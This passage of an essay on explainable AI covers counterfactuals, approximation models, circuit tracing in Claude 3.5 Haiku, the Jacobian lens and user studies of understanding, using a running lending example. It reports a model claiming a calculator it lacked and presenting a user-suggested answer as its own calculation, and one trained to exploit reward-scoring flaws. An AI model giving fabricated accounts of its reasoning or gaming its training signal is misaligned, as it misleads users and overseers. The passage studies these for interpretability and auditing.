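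Counterfactuals would be useful to the regulator. If the closest one changes someone's race, the network's treatment of that person depends on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant. In the same test, the counterfactuals for white students never changed race. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistical analysis is likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

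Counterfactuals avoid the inaccuracy of approximation models, but Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that each one gives only a single alternative case. If that case is irrelevant to what the applicant wants to know, such as whether the decision to refuse her was justified, she can't conclude anything useful from it.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez adds that there is no principled way to choose a measure of distance, and that small changes to an input can lead to drastically different counterfactuals. Two applicants with almost identical finances might therefore get different advice from the lender. Both pieces of advice could be true, since there is usually more than one way to get approved, but either applicant would struggle to learn from them how the network treats people in general.

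### When changing one input changes another

A counterfactual explanation can be true and still be bad advice, because it assumes that all the other inputs stay the same, and acting on it may change them. Suppose the network's inputs also include how long applicants have been in their current job. The loan officer tells the applicant that the network would have approved her with an income of $48,000 instead of $40,000. She finds a new job that pays $48,000, but her time in her current job falls from six years to zero, and the network rejects her again.

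Wachter and colleagues admit that they naively assume inputs are independent, and they defend this in two ways. First, people can use counterfactuals to check their data for mistakes. If the lender recorded the applicant's income as $40,000 when she already earned $48,000, correcting the figure wouldn't affect how long she had been in her job. Second, an accurate causal model is hard to build and explain to lay people. Wachter and colleagues also suggest calculating a change in income together with a change of career, so that the explanation describes something that could really happen.

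The first defence works for an applicant who wants to contest the lender's refusal because of an error. The second works less well for an applicant who wants to reapply, because the lender's difficulty in building a causal model doesn't make the advice safer.

This is partly why Páez says that people don't learn from counterfactuals why an output changes. Counterfactuals don't show how the inputs are connected with one another and with the output. Some of these connections are in the network, such as the way it weighs debt against credit history. Others are in the world, such as the fact that changing jobs resets a person's time in the job. An approximation model can show only the connections in the network. That might be enough for this applicant. She already knows what happens when she changes jobs, so a tree with questions about both income and time in the job would alert her to the problem.

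Páez cites Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, who argue that people need causal knowledge of the world to change an unfavourable decision, but admit that the underlying causal model is rarely known. He concludes that people need simpler surrogate models that are "causal enough" for the user to see how the parts depend on one another. But a surrogate that the developer fits only to the network's decisions contains no information about jobs or incomes in the world. The developer or the applicant has to add that knowledge, and could add it to a counterfactual just as well.

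### Helping people act or helping them understand

Computer scientists use "recourse" to mean a person's ability to get an unfavourable decision changed. Páez writes that Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in their chapter *Explanation hacking*, argue that explanations aimed at understanding are ethically preferable to those aimed at recourse.

Recourse could serve the lender better than the applicant. If the loan officer mentions only the $3,000 when the applicant's country of birth also made the difference, the applicant will probably pay off the debt without learning that she may have grounds for a complaint. Advice about how to get approved takes the network's standards for granted and leaves the applicant to meet them.

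Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that malicious explainers could choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision, but they think this risk is particularly acute when the explainer is trying to promote trust or understanding. The lender could just as easily show the applicant a decision tree that leaves out country of birth and let her feel she understands the network. So aiming at understanding doesn't protect people from a lender that wants to mislead them, unless someone else can check what the explanation leaves out.

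An applicant who needs the money next month may also have good reason to care more about recourse than about understanding. The ethical argument seems most convincing as a reason to give her understanding as well as recourse. If she knows what would get her approved and whether the network considered her country of birth, she can decide whether to pay off the debt or complain.

### Trusting a model that nobody understands

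Some philosophers think people can often use an opaque model responsibly without any explanation of how it works. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argued that when people treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, they overlook other ways to justify decisions or prevent discrimination. For example, the regulator could compare the network's approval rates for immigrants and non-immigrants with similar finances. She would probably learn more about discrimination from that than from a description of the hidden layers.

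In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex John London (2019) argues that theories about mechanisms in medicine are often too uncertain to rely on, so doctors should care more about whether careful testing shows that something works. The same reasoning would apply to a diagnostic model. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises people's moods.

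*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm's results if there is good evidence that it is reliable. This evidence includes methods for verifying and validating the algorithm, tests of its robustness, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Páez's warning about changing data doesn't refute this view, because the evidence goes beyond a record of accurate predictions. Robustness tests and expert knowledge could both help people anticipate such a change.

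These arguments are good when the people who rely on the model want what it reliably delivers. A patient and her doctor both want a correct diagnosis, but the lender and the refused applicant want different things. A network that reliably keeps losses low could still refuse many people who would have repaid. The lender doesn't usually find out that they would have, so it has much less evidence about how reliable its refusals are. Durán and Jongsma themselves think reliable results don't settle what a doctor ought to do. Similarly, a reliable prediction that someone will default doesn't settle whether it is fair to refuse her on that basis.

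Páez accepts that accurate outputs are sometimes enough. With Amazon's book recommendations and Netflix's film suggestions, he says, the owner and the user may be satisfied without understanding the model, although the developer wouldn't be. If the lender used a second model to sort its mail by department, that might be a similar case. A mistake would delay a letter by a day. Staff would need to know how often this happens and whom to tell, but not why the model sent a complaint to the mortgage department.

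Páez and the reliabilists agree that some people need only dependable outputs, but disagree about how high the stakes can be before those aren't enough. When an applicant is refused, her purpose matters too, because she couldn't work out what to do next just from knowing that the model is perfectly reliable.

### Two problems for Páez

Páez prefers approximation models to methods that give only functional understanding. But a developer can build an approximation model without looking inside the target model. The method of Bastani and colleagues, for example, can extract a decision tree from any model the developer can run. Suppose the lender has two networks that work differently inside but make the same decision on every possible application. If the developer extracts a tree from each, using the same inputs and settings, she will get the same tree twice. She can't learn anything from it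 about how one network works that isn't also true of the other. The tree therefore seems to give only functional understanding, in the sense of understanding how outputs vary with inputs.

Páez comes close to accepting this in *Axe the X in XAI*, where he writes that we should see the relation between approximation models and their targets in functional terms. But in 2019 he equated a mechanistic understanding of a decision with a local objectual understanding of the model, and contrasted both with functional understanding. If approximation models reveal no mechanism, he must either stop equating mechanistic with objectual understanding or drop his claim that these models are the best route to objectual understanding.

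His best reply would be to drop the equation. The parts that someone grasps in objectual understanding could be the inputs and outputs of the function that the network computes, rather than its hidden units. *Axe the X in XAI* treats this function as the subject of a global explanation. On this view, the loan officer has some objectual understanding if she sees how debt, income and credit history together affect the decision. A tree might give her that understanding, but a single fact about $3,000 doesn't.

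This reply seems right, and it still distinguishes an approximation model from an isolated counterfactual. But it also reduces Páez's objection to functional understanding to an objection to having too few facts, or facts that nobody has put together. Twenty well-chosen counterfactuals might let the loan officer see the same pattern that the tree shows. Buijsman, whom Páez quotes with approval, says that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation, which allows that some counterfactuals could help.

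Páez could also require approximation models to draw on more than inputs and outputs. The developer might use what she knows about the network's internals, or build causal knowledge about borrowers into the tree. His phrase "causal enough" suggests such a requirement, and he thinks scientists would need much more causal detail than lay users. He doesn't say what such a model would look like, so it is hard to tell whether a loan officer could follow it.

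The other problem comes from Páez's later account of understanding as success in use, in which he endorses Ylikoski's view that we judge understanding by performance. Suppose one loan officer has studied the tree and another has studied only counterfactuals, and they answer what-if questions about new applications equally well. By Ylikoski's standard, they understand the network equally well, at least for that purpose. Páez can't then call the second officer's understanding inferior because it came from input–output explanations.

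He could reasonably reply that the two officers won't in fact do equally well, and he cites user studies in which people learned little from counterfactuals. But then experiments would have to settle whether input–output explanations are enough, and the results could differ between groups of stakeholders.

Or he could point to tasks that no one can do with input–output knowledge alone. Suppose the lender wants to stop the network from penalising recent immigrants without retraining it, and the two networks with identical decisions store the penalty in different places. The developer could predict every decision either network makes and still not know which weights to change. She needs mechanistic understanding to find them, and she would show it by changing the right ones.

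## Explaining large language models with approximation models

To find where a network stores a penalty, the developer could use an approximation model that imitates the network's internal steps as well as its decisions. The lender's decision tree doesn't imitate the internal steps, but researchers have built approximation models that do so for large language models.

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It writes an answer one token at a time, so a single decision is a single token. Suppose the lender uses such a model to read letters from refused applicants asking for a review. The model recommends either "uphold" or "reconsider" and then writes a short reason. The loan officer can read that reason, but it is also model output and may not describe how the model reached its recommendation.

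### Replacing neurons with features

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. A block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes the information at each position. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each position that later layers use as input.

The neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. A likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, replaced the neurons with a much larger set of units called features. The procedure is roughly as follows:

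1. Run the original model on a large amount of text. At each layer *k*, this gives the residual stream, *x*ₖ, and the output of the MLP, *y*ₖ.
2. Calculate how active each feature is: *a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ*x*ₖ). *E*ₖ is a table of trainable weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero.
3. Use the features to reconstruct the MLP's output: *ŷ*ₖ = Σ *D*ⱼₖ*a*ⱼ, summed over every layer *j* up to and including *k*. *D*ⱼₖ holds the weights from features at layer *j* to the output at layer *k*.
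4. Adjust *E* and *D* to make the total of Σ ‖*ŷ*ₖ − *y*ₖ‖² and a penalty for active features as small as possible. The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token, which leaves fewer to interpret.
5. Run the language model with *ŷ*ₖ in place of *y*ₖ at every layer, leaving attention as it was. This is the replacement model.

Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active. If these are mostly about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature.

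For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. That result is better than it looks next to the credit tree's 93%, because the tree chooses between two answers and a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues also excluded easy cases by testing only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that picks a different token half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer.

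### Adding the error back

To explain one output, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for the prompt that produced it. At each layer and position, they add back the difference between the original MLP's output and the features' reconstruction of it. They also fix the attention patterns and the divisors the model uses to rescale its numbers at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original.

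This perfect match isn't evidence that the features are right. The lender's developer could raise her tree's fidelity from 93% to 100% on the 1,000 test applicants by attaching a list of the 70 on which it disagrees with the network, but nobody would understand the network any better. The corrections do show how much the features miss. In one example, Ameisen and colleagues could trace about 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began in corrections that nobody can interpret.

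They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (which they call error nodes) and the possible output tokens. An arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight

*A* = *aₛ* · *w*

where *aₛ* is the activity of *s*, and *w* is how strongly *s* feeds into *t* in the local replacement. Since attention and rescaling are fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature receives 4 from "Dallas", 1.5 from "state" and 0.5 from an error node, "Dallas" supplies two thirds of its input.

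Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the link between the two cities or represented Texas as an intermediate step.

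In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also had direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in the "Texas" features fell, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model answered with other state capitals. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

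This is good evidence that the model's answer depended partly on a representation of Texas, because swapping features unrelated to states would be unlikely to produce Sacramento. A moderate factivist could accept "the model represented Texas as a step toward answering Austin" as a true central claim, even though the graph leaves out much of the computation. It is harder to say whether the individual features and arrows also describe the model accurately.

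### Whether the features belong to the model

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement model could reproduce every MLP output on its training text and still work differently from the original. One reason to expect this is that training penalizes the replacement model for active features.

Suppose one layer of a model represents Copenhagen, and a later layer uses that to represent Denmark. A faithful replacement would have a feature for each step. But a feature can write to all later layers, so if Denmark always follows from Copenhagen in the training text, a single "Copenhagen" feature could reproduce both results. Training penalises each feature in proportion to tanh(*c* · ‖*d*‖ · *a*), where *a* is the feature's activity, ‖*d*‖ is the combined size of its output weights, and *c* is a constant. If *c* · ‖*d*‖ · *a* is 1 for each step, the total penalty is 2 × tanh(1) ≈ 1.52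 with two features and tanh(√2) ≈ 0.89 with one feature that produces both results. The reconstruction is equally good either way, so training favours the single feature, which leaves out the step from Copenhagen to Denmark.

Something similar may have happened with a real prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. When Ameisen and colleagues gave each layer its own separate set of features, the graph showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing one another over several layers. When they used features that could write to all later layers, this reinforcement disappeared, and the average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the reinforcement does occur in the original model, the graph omits part of the mechanism it is meant to reveal.

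The features researchers find also depend on how many they train. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger replacement models tended to have even narrower features. Researchers can also mislabel features. From example texts alone, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

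Philosophers have also asked what it takes to test explanations like these. Raleigh and Knoks cite a 2025 paper on explanation in XAI by Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, whose title begins *Put it to the test*. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, an attribution graph has to undergo tests that it could fail, but some intervention tests are easier to pass than they look.

Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groupings before measuring the effects of an intervention, so they couldn't adjust these to fit the results. But they held activity fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically matched the graph. They also typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch to Sacramento.

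Broader tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues switched features off in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the graphs' estimates. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about a single step than about a long chain of steps.

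Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method, according to the interpretability platform Neuronpedia. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published cases from these successes. One limitation is that the graphs don't explain why attention goes where it does. When a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose "B", but the graph showed little more than that "B" labelled the correct answer. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

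### Reading unspoken words

A method from 2026 avoids training features at all. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which describes a model's internal state with words from the model's own vocabulary. It uses one table of numbers for each layer ℓ:

*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*_final / ∂*h*ₗ]

Here *h*ₗ and *h*_final are the residual stream at layer ℓ and at the last layer. The table records how a small change at layer ℓ affects the last layer at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying *h*ₗ by the table and applying the model's usual output step gives a list of words that *h*ₗ tends to make the model produce.

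The lens is also an approximation model, because it replaces all the layers after ℓ with a single linear step. In one demonstration, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven" in successive layers, although neither word was in the sentence.

They use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's internal activity that a few of these words can describe. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. To test whether it affects the model's answers, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before the model answered, they swapped the word directions for its choice and another item, such as soccer and rugby. The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

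They then split fuller representations of the concepts into two parts and swapped each at equal strength. Swapping the part inside the J-space, typically 6–7% of a representation's variation, succeeded in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder succeeded in 5%. So what the model reports depends heavily on a small part of what it represents.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses that Anthropic invited from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. One commentator, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. He is convinced that models store intermediate results in something like a working memory, but he calls the lens an approximation that will miss some concepts and falsely report others, partly because it covers only concepts that correspond to a single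 token. He expects it to be most useful for suggesting hypotheses.

These results make it more plausible that an unspoken concept such as Texas is part of the model rather than an artefact of trained features. They don't show that the arrows between such concepts in an attribution graph are correct.

### Who comes to understand what

A researcher who has studied the Dallas graph and run the interventions has some objectual understanding of one output. She sees how the city, the state and the request for a capital work together, and can predict what will happen if she replaces Texas with California. Unlike someone who knows only inputs and outputs, she can also say which internal features to change. Páez wanted this kind of understanding from approximation models, and the credit tree couldn't provide it.

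Each graph is a very local explanation, though, because it covers only one token in one text. The researcher would need a separate graph for each token of a longer answer. Even after pruning, a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Lindsey and colleagues published simpler diagrams, which they made by grouping related features by hand and leaving out most of the rest.

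In the lender's case, the developer could trace why the language model wrote "uphold" in response to the applicant's letter. Suppose the graph shows that features for informal English contributed strongly, and suppressing them changes the recommendation to "reconsider". The developer would then know where to start correcting the model. The applicant couldn't read the graph, but the developer could tell her that her writing style had affected the recommendation. That would give her grounds to complain, although she would have to trust the developer's explanation.

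*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) proposes a similar division. Researchers and developers get circuit tracing; regulators and auditors get logs, counterfactual reasoning and reproducible justifications; and end users get simple explanations in everyday language. The paper proposes what each group needs but doesn't show that meeting those needs improves understanding.

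The regulator would learn little from a single graph about how the model treats applicants in general. To find out whether the model penalises informal English, she could have the developer rewrite 1,000 letters in formal English and count how many recommendations change. That test requires no features. A graph could still help her decide what to test, since she might not have thought of informal English on her own.

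Internal methods can sometimes reveal more general behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring systems used to train language models. A feature related to those flaws was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of 100 texts with the same content and no conversational format. The model had a habit of adding a verse about the task to the end of a poem. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features of this kind, the probability that the model would begin such a verse fell from about 48% to 12% in one example. An auditor would value such a finding but would need access to the model's internals and expert help. Lindsey and colleagues also knew in advance what the model had been trained to do.

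Oh and Jin warn that a faithful explanation describes only the model, and their warning applies to these methods too. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a pregnant patient and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances, and the graph showed features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead. From this, a doctor could learn which diagnosis the suggestion depended on, but not whether the patient has the condition.

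### When the model explains itself

Most people who use a language model see its written reasons rather than a graph. The model gives these reasons either after its answer or before it, in a series of steps called a chain of thought. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues distinguish plausible explanations, which seem reasonable to a person, from faithful ones, which describe what actually led to the output. A language model learns from human writing, so it can produce plausible reasons whether or not they are faithful.

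For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed two routes working in parallel. One estimated the sum at around 92, while the other computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

The interventions mostly supported the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model's answer became 98, which was about the right size but had the wrong last digit. The stated method is a correct way to add, so it would help a pupil learn addition, but it would mislead someone who wants to know how the model adds.

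Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from examples of people explaining sums, but developed its own way of adding because it was trained to produce right answers. A similar gap between how a model works and how it explains itself could arise at the lender, where the model might write that a letter "doesn't explain the late payment" because people often give that reason for refusing a request.

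They also compared three chains of thought. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In the last, the user asked for five times that cosine and said he had got 4 by hand. The model worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8 for the cosine, then presented 0.8 as the result of its calculation.

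To check this, Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer that the user suggested. The model's reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer in the cosine problem, but reached the correct answer every time in the square-root problem. This test is useful because it doesn't depend on the features, and someone with no access to the model's internals could run it.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often stated reasons are unfaithful. To estimate a rate, the lender's developer could change one detail in many letters, such as the applicant's name, and look only at the cases where the recommendation changes. Suppose she changes the name in 1,000 letters and 50 recommendations change. If the written reasons mention the name in only 10 of those 50 cases, they reflect its influence 20% of the time. This figure would apply only to names, so she would have to repeat the test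 for other details.

Work on the J-space helps explain how a model's reports can reflect some of its internal states but not others. Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept, such as lightning, into a model's internal state and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. It named the concept in most trials. But a model can also use information that isn't in the J-space. When a sentence called for an adjective, the model supplied one, although the word "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked the model to name the part of speech.

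Dehaene and colleagues describe an even clearer separation between what a model reports about a passage's language and what guides its writing. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it.

Dehaene and Naccache note that people also invent accounts of their own mental processes. But the developer can rerun the model, which she can't do with a person. If the model writes that the letter doesn't explain the late payment, she can add an explanation to the letter and leave everything else unchanged. If the recommendation is still "uphold", explaining the late payment wouldn't have helped the applicant, so the loan officer shouldn't tell the applicant to write again with an explanation.

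## Testing whether a stakeholder understands

The developer can check whether an explanation is true by rerunning the model, but not whether the loan officer has understood it. The lender has to test that by asking the loan officer questions whose answers she hasn't already been given.

If understanding is a set of abilities, an applicant's answers to test questions are about the best evidence of it the lender can get. Speith and colleagues found earlier experiments on four of their six abilities: assessing, predicting, intervening and explaining. They knew of none on designing. For the sixth, recognising what an explanation shows, most researchers assume that people can do it. That assumption is risky with ordinary applicants, because someone who can't read a bar chart will fail every later question, whatever the chart shows about the network.

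### Five measures

A common test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output on new cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it in 2017. For example, a loan officer might see an explanation and then guess the network's decision on each application. The more often her guesses match the network's decisions, the better she understands it in this respect, whether or not those decisions are good. *CoAX* (2026) treats this ability as a prerequisite for working well with an AI system, and therefore tests it separately from the quality of people's final decisions.

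A test that asks people to predict a model's output can give the answers away if it shows them explanations of the test cases. LIME's explanations, for instance, often come with the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by explaining some cases and testing people on others.

Researchers can also ask people to predict how changing an input would affect the model's output, which is called counterfactual simulation. Hase and Bansal showed people an input, the model's output and an explanation, then asked what the model would do with an altered version of the input. A test like this would show whether the refused applicant knows what happens if she closes her oldest credit card. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) describes a harder task, in which people have to find a change that would alter the output. This is closer to what she faces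 when she wants to reapply.

Three other measures are naming the factor that decided a case, spotting the model's errors, and rating one's own understanding. People can do well on any of the five without understanding the network:

| Measure | What the lender might ask the loan officer | How she could do well without understanding the network |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Will the network approve this applicant? | She gives the usual answer, or judges the applicant herself |
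| Predicting the effect of a change | Would it still refuse her with $3,000 less debt? | She remembers this one fact from a letter |
| Naming the decisive factor | What counted most against her? | She repeats a phrase from the explanation |
| Spotting errors | Which of these refusals look wrong? | She knows a lot about lending |
| Self-rating | How well do you understand the network? | She overestimates her understanding |

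### Scoring a forward simulation test

Suppose the developer tests the loan officer on 40 past applications, 32 of which the network approved. Someone who answers "approve" every time gets 32 right, or 80%. If the loan officer also scores 80%, her score doesn't show whether she understands the network. She may have spotted four of the eight refusals and got four approvals wrong, or she may have answered "approve" every time without reading the applications.

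The developer can fix the test by choosing 20 approvals and 20 refusals. Always answering "approve" then scores 50%, the same as the average score from tossing a coin. A coin-tosser gets 26 or more of the 40 right only about 4% of the time, so a score of 26 is some evidence that the loan officer has learned something.

However, her score on the balanced set doesn't show how often she would be right at work. Suppose she is right on 18 of the 20 approvals and 12 of the 20 refusals, which is 75% overall. In an ordinary week, when the network approves 80% of applicants, she would be right about 84% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60%). The lender should therefore report her accuracy on approvals and on refusals separately, and the figure for refusals matters more to refused applicants.

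An experienced loan officer might also do well by ignoring the network and judging who will repay. If the network is right about 90% of borrowers and she is right about all of them, her judgements will match its decisions 90% of the time. Hase and Bansal balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that knowing the true answers didn't help. The lender can't quite do the same, because it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. But it could first ask its loan officers what they would decide, then include equal numbers of cases where they agree and disagree with the network.

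The test also has to distinguish understanding the network from understanding the decision tree that imitates it. A loan officer who follows the tree perfectly will match the network on about 37 of 40 randomly chosen applications, because the tree's fidelity is 93%. But if the developer tests her on 20 randomly chosen self-employed applicants, she will match it on only about 12, because the tree's fidelity for them is 60%. Although she understands the tree, she would give many self-employed people the wrong reason for their refusals.

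*Rules or Weights?* compares people's answers with either the AI model's prediction or the explanation model's. The lender could score every answer both ways. If the loan officer's answers match the explanation model, here a tree, but not the AI model, a network, she has read the tree correctly and the developer needs a better tree. If they match neither, the tree may be fine and she may need a clearer one-page guide to it.

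A loan officer who has read the developer's note about the tree's limits might reasonably answer "I can't tell" for a self-employed applicant. Hase and Bansal instead made people predict every case, because otherwise a method that explains only a few easy cases could get a high score. The lender could ask the loan officer for a guess every time, then ask whether she would be willing to tell the applicant that guess. It would be a good result if she guessed wrong about self-employed applicants but declined to tell them anything.

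### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Experiments published between 2018 and 2021 mostly found that explanations helped a little or not at all.

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether saliency maps helped 64 people with a technical background predict a network's classifications. A saliency map colours the parts of an image that counted most in the classification. Participants predicted whether the network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 images. Before each prediction, they saw 12 similar images with the network's results, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for them. The group with maps was right 60.7% of the time and the group without them 55.1%, a difference of less than one correct answer per person over the 14 images. If the maps had no effect,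 a difference that large would arise about 4.5% of the time.

Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants studied examples and predicted the model's outputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. People can learn a good deal from examples alone, so this design shows what the explanations add.

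LIME improved people's predictions of the income model's outputs by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Explanations that compared a case with a typical one improved people's predictions about altered inputs by almost 10 points, from an average of 63%. None of the other 18 comparisons in the two main tables showed a clear effect. With 20 comparisons, about one would usually pass the standard statistical test by luck, so two successes are weak evidence. The comparisons also overlap, because the tables group many of the same answers in two different ways. But most of the estimates were uncertain by 8 points or more in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

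In *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021), healthy participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and received advice from a system about their insulin dose. Some got a rule, for example that the system would have advised a normal dose if the temperature had been above 30 degrees. Others got two examples of similar past situations, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had. A control group got no explanation. Rules slightly improved participants' understanding of the system, but neither kind of explanation led to better decisions about the dose. According to unsigned reading notes on the paper, rules helped participants identify the decisive factor, but neither rules nor examples taught them to predict the system's advice.

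Both the rules and the examples concerned a single piece of advice, and van der Waa and colleagues think this may be why they helped so little. That supports Páez's complaint about isolated counterfactuals. But a more recent experiment suggests that better counterfactuals can help. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people given interval counterfactuals, which show a range of values instead of a single one, understood the model significantly better than a control group without explanations. Earlier experiments on single-value counterfactuals had mixed results. People consistently said that these explanations helped them understand, but in at least three studies, including the one on insulin, objective tests didn't confirm it.

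The lender could give the applicant an interval, telling her that the network would approve her with any debt up to $16,000 if nothing else changed. This tells her more than the statement about $3,000, because she also learns that paying off extra debt wouldn't hurt her. It still wouldn't tell her what happens if she closes a card. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* also reports that explanations helped people decide when shown alongside the AI's prediction, but that what people learned carried over only to a limited extent. An applicant who can read an interval correctly may be no better at predicting the network's decisions without one.

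Letting people ask questions seems to help them understand an AI system. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with an assistant that people could question. People who used the assistant understood the AI system better and trusted it more. But both groups relied on the system too much, and this overreliance was worse when a large language model ran the conversation. This gives the lender a reason to let the applicant question the loan officer, and to be careful about replacing the officer with a chatbot.

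These results are hard to combine into one estimate. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that user studies often reach conflicting conclusions about whether explanations improve trust, usability, understanding or task performance. Rong and colleagues attribute these conflicts mainly to differences in method. The experiments described here also differ a lot in method. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested people on new images without maps, while van der Waa and colleagues measured the quality of people's decisions.

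### Naming the factor and predicting the output

People who can name what a model relies on can't always predict what it will do. The participants in the saliency map experiment also listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 84% of the features they listed were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% without maps. The maps had a large effect on what participants said about the network but only a small effect on their predictions.

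Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest some reasons for this. Someone who knows only that a horse's legs matter doesn't know how far the network's score would fall if the legs were out of view. Contrast and lighting can also affect the result, but a map can't highlight them because they don't belong to any one part of the image. Similarly, a loan officer at the lender could correctly say that debt counted most and still be unable to tell an applicant how much debt is too much.

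Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that people can also predict well yet name the wrong factor. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each line contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random place, among other peaks and valleys of similar size that didn't affect the class. A coloured overlay marked the part that decided the class but didn't show whether it was a peak or a valley, so people still had to work out the rule. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the classes of 20 more without it.

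Baer and colleagues also varied how accurate the overlay was. One group saw it in exactly the right place, while the other groups saw it shifted so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the part that mattered.

| Overlap with the right place | Average score (guessing gives 50%) | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 |
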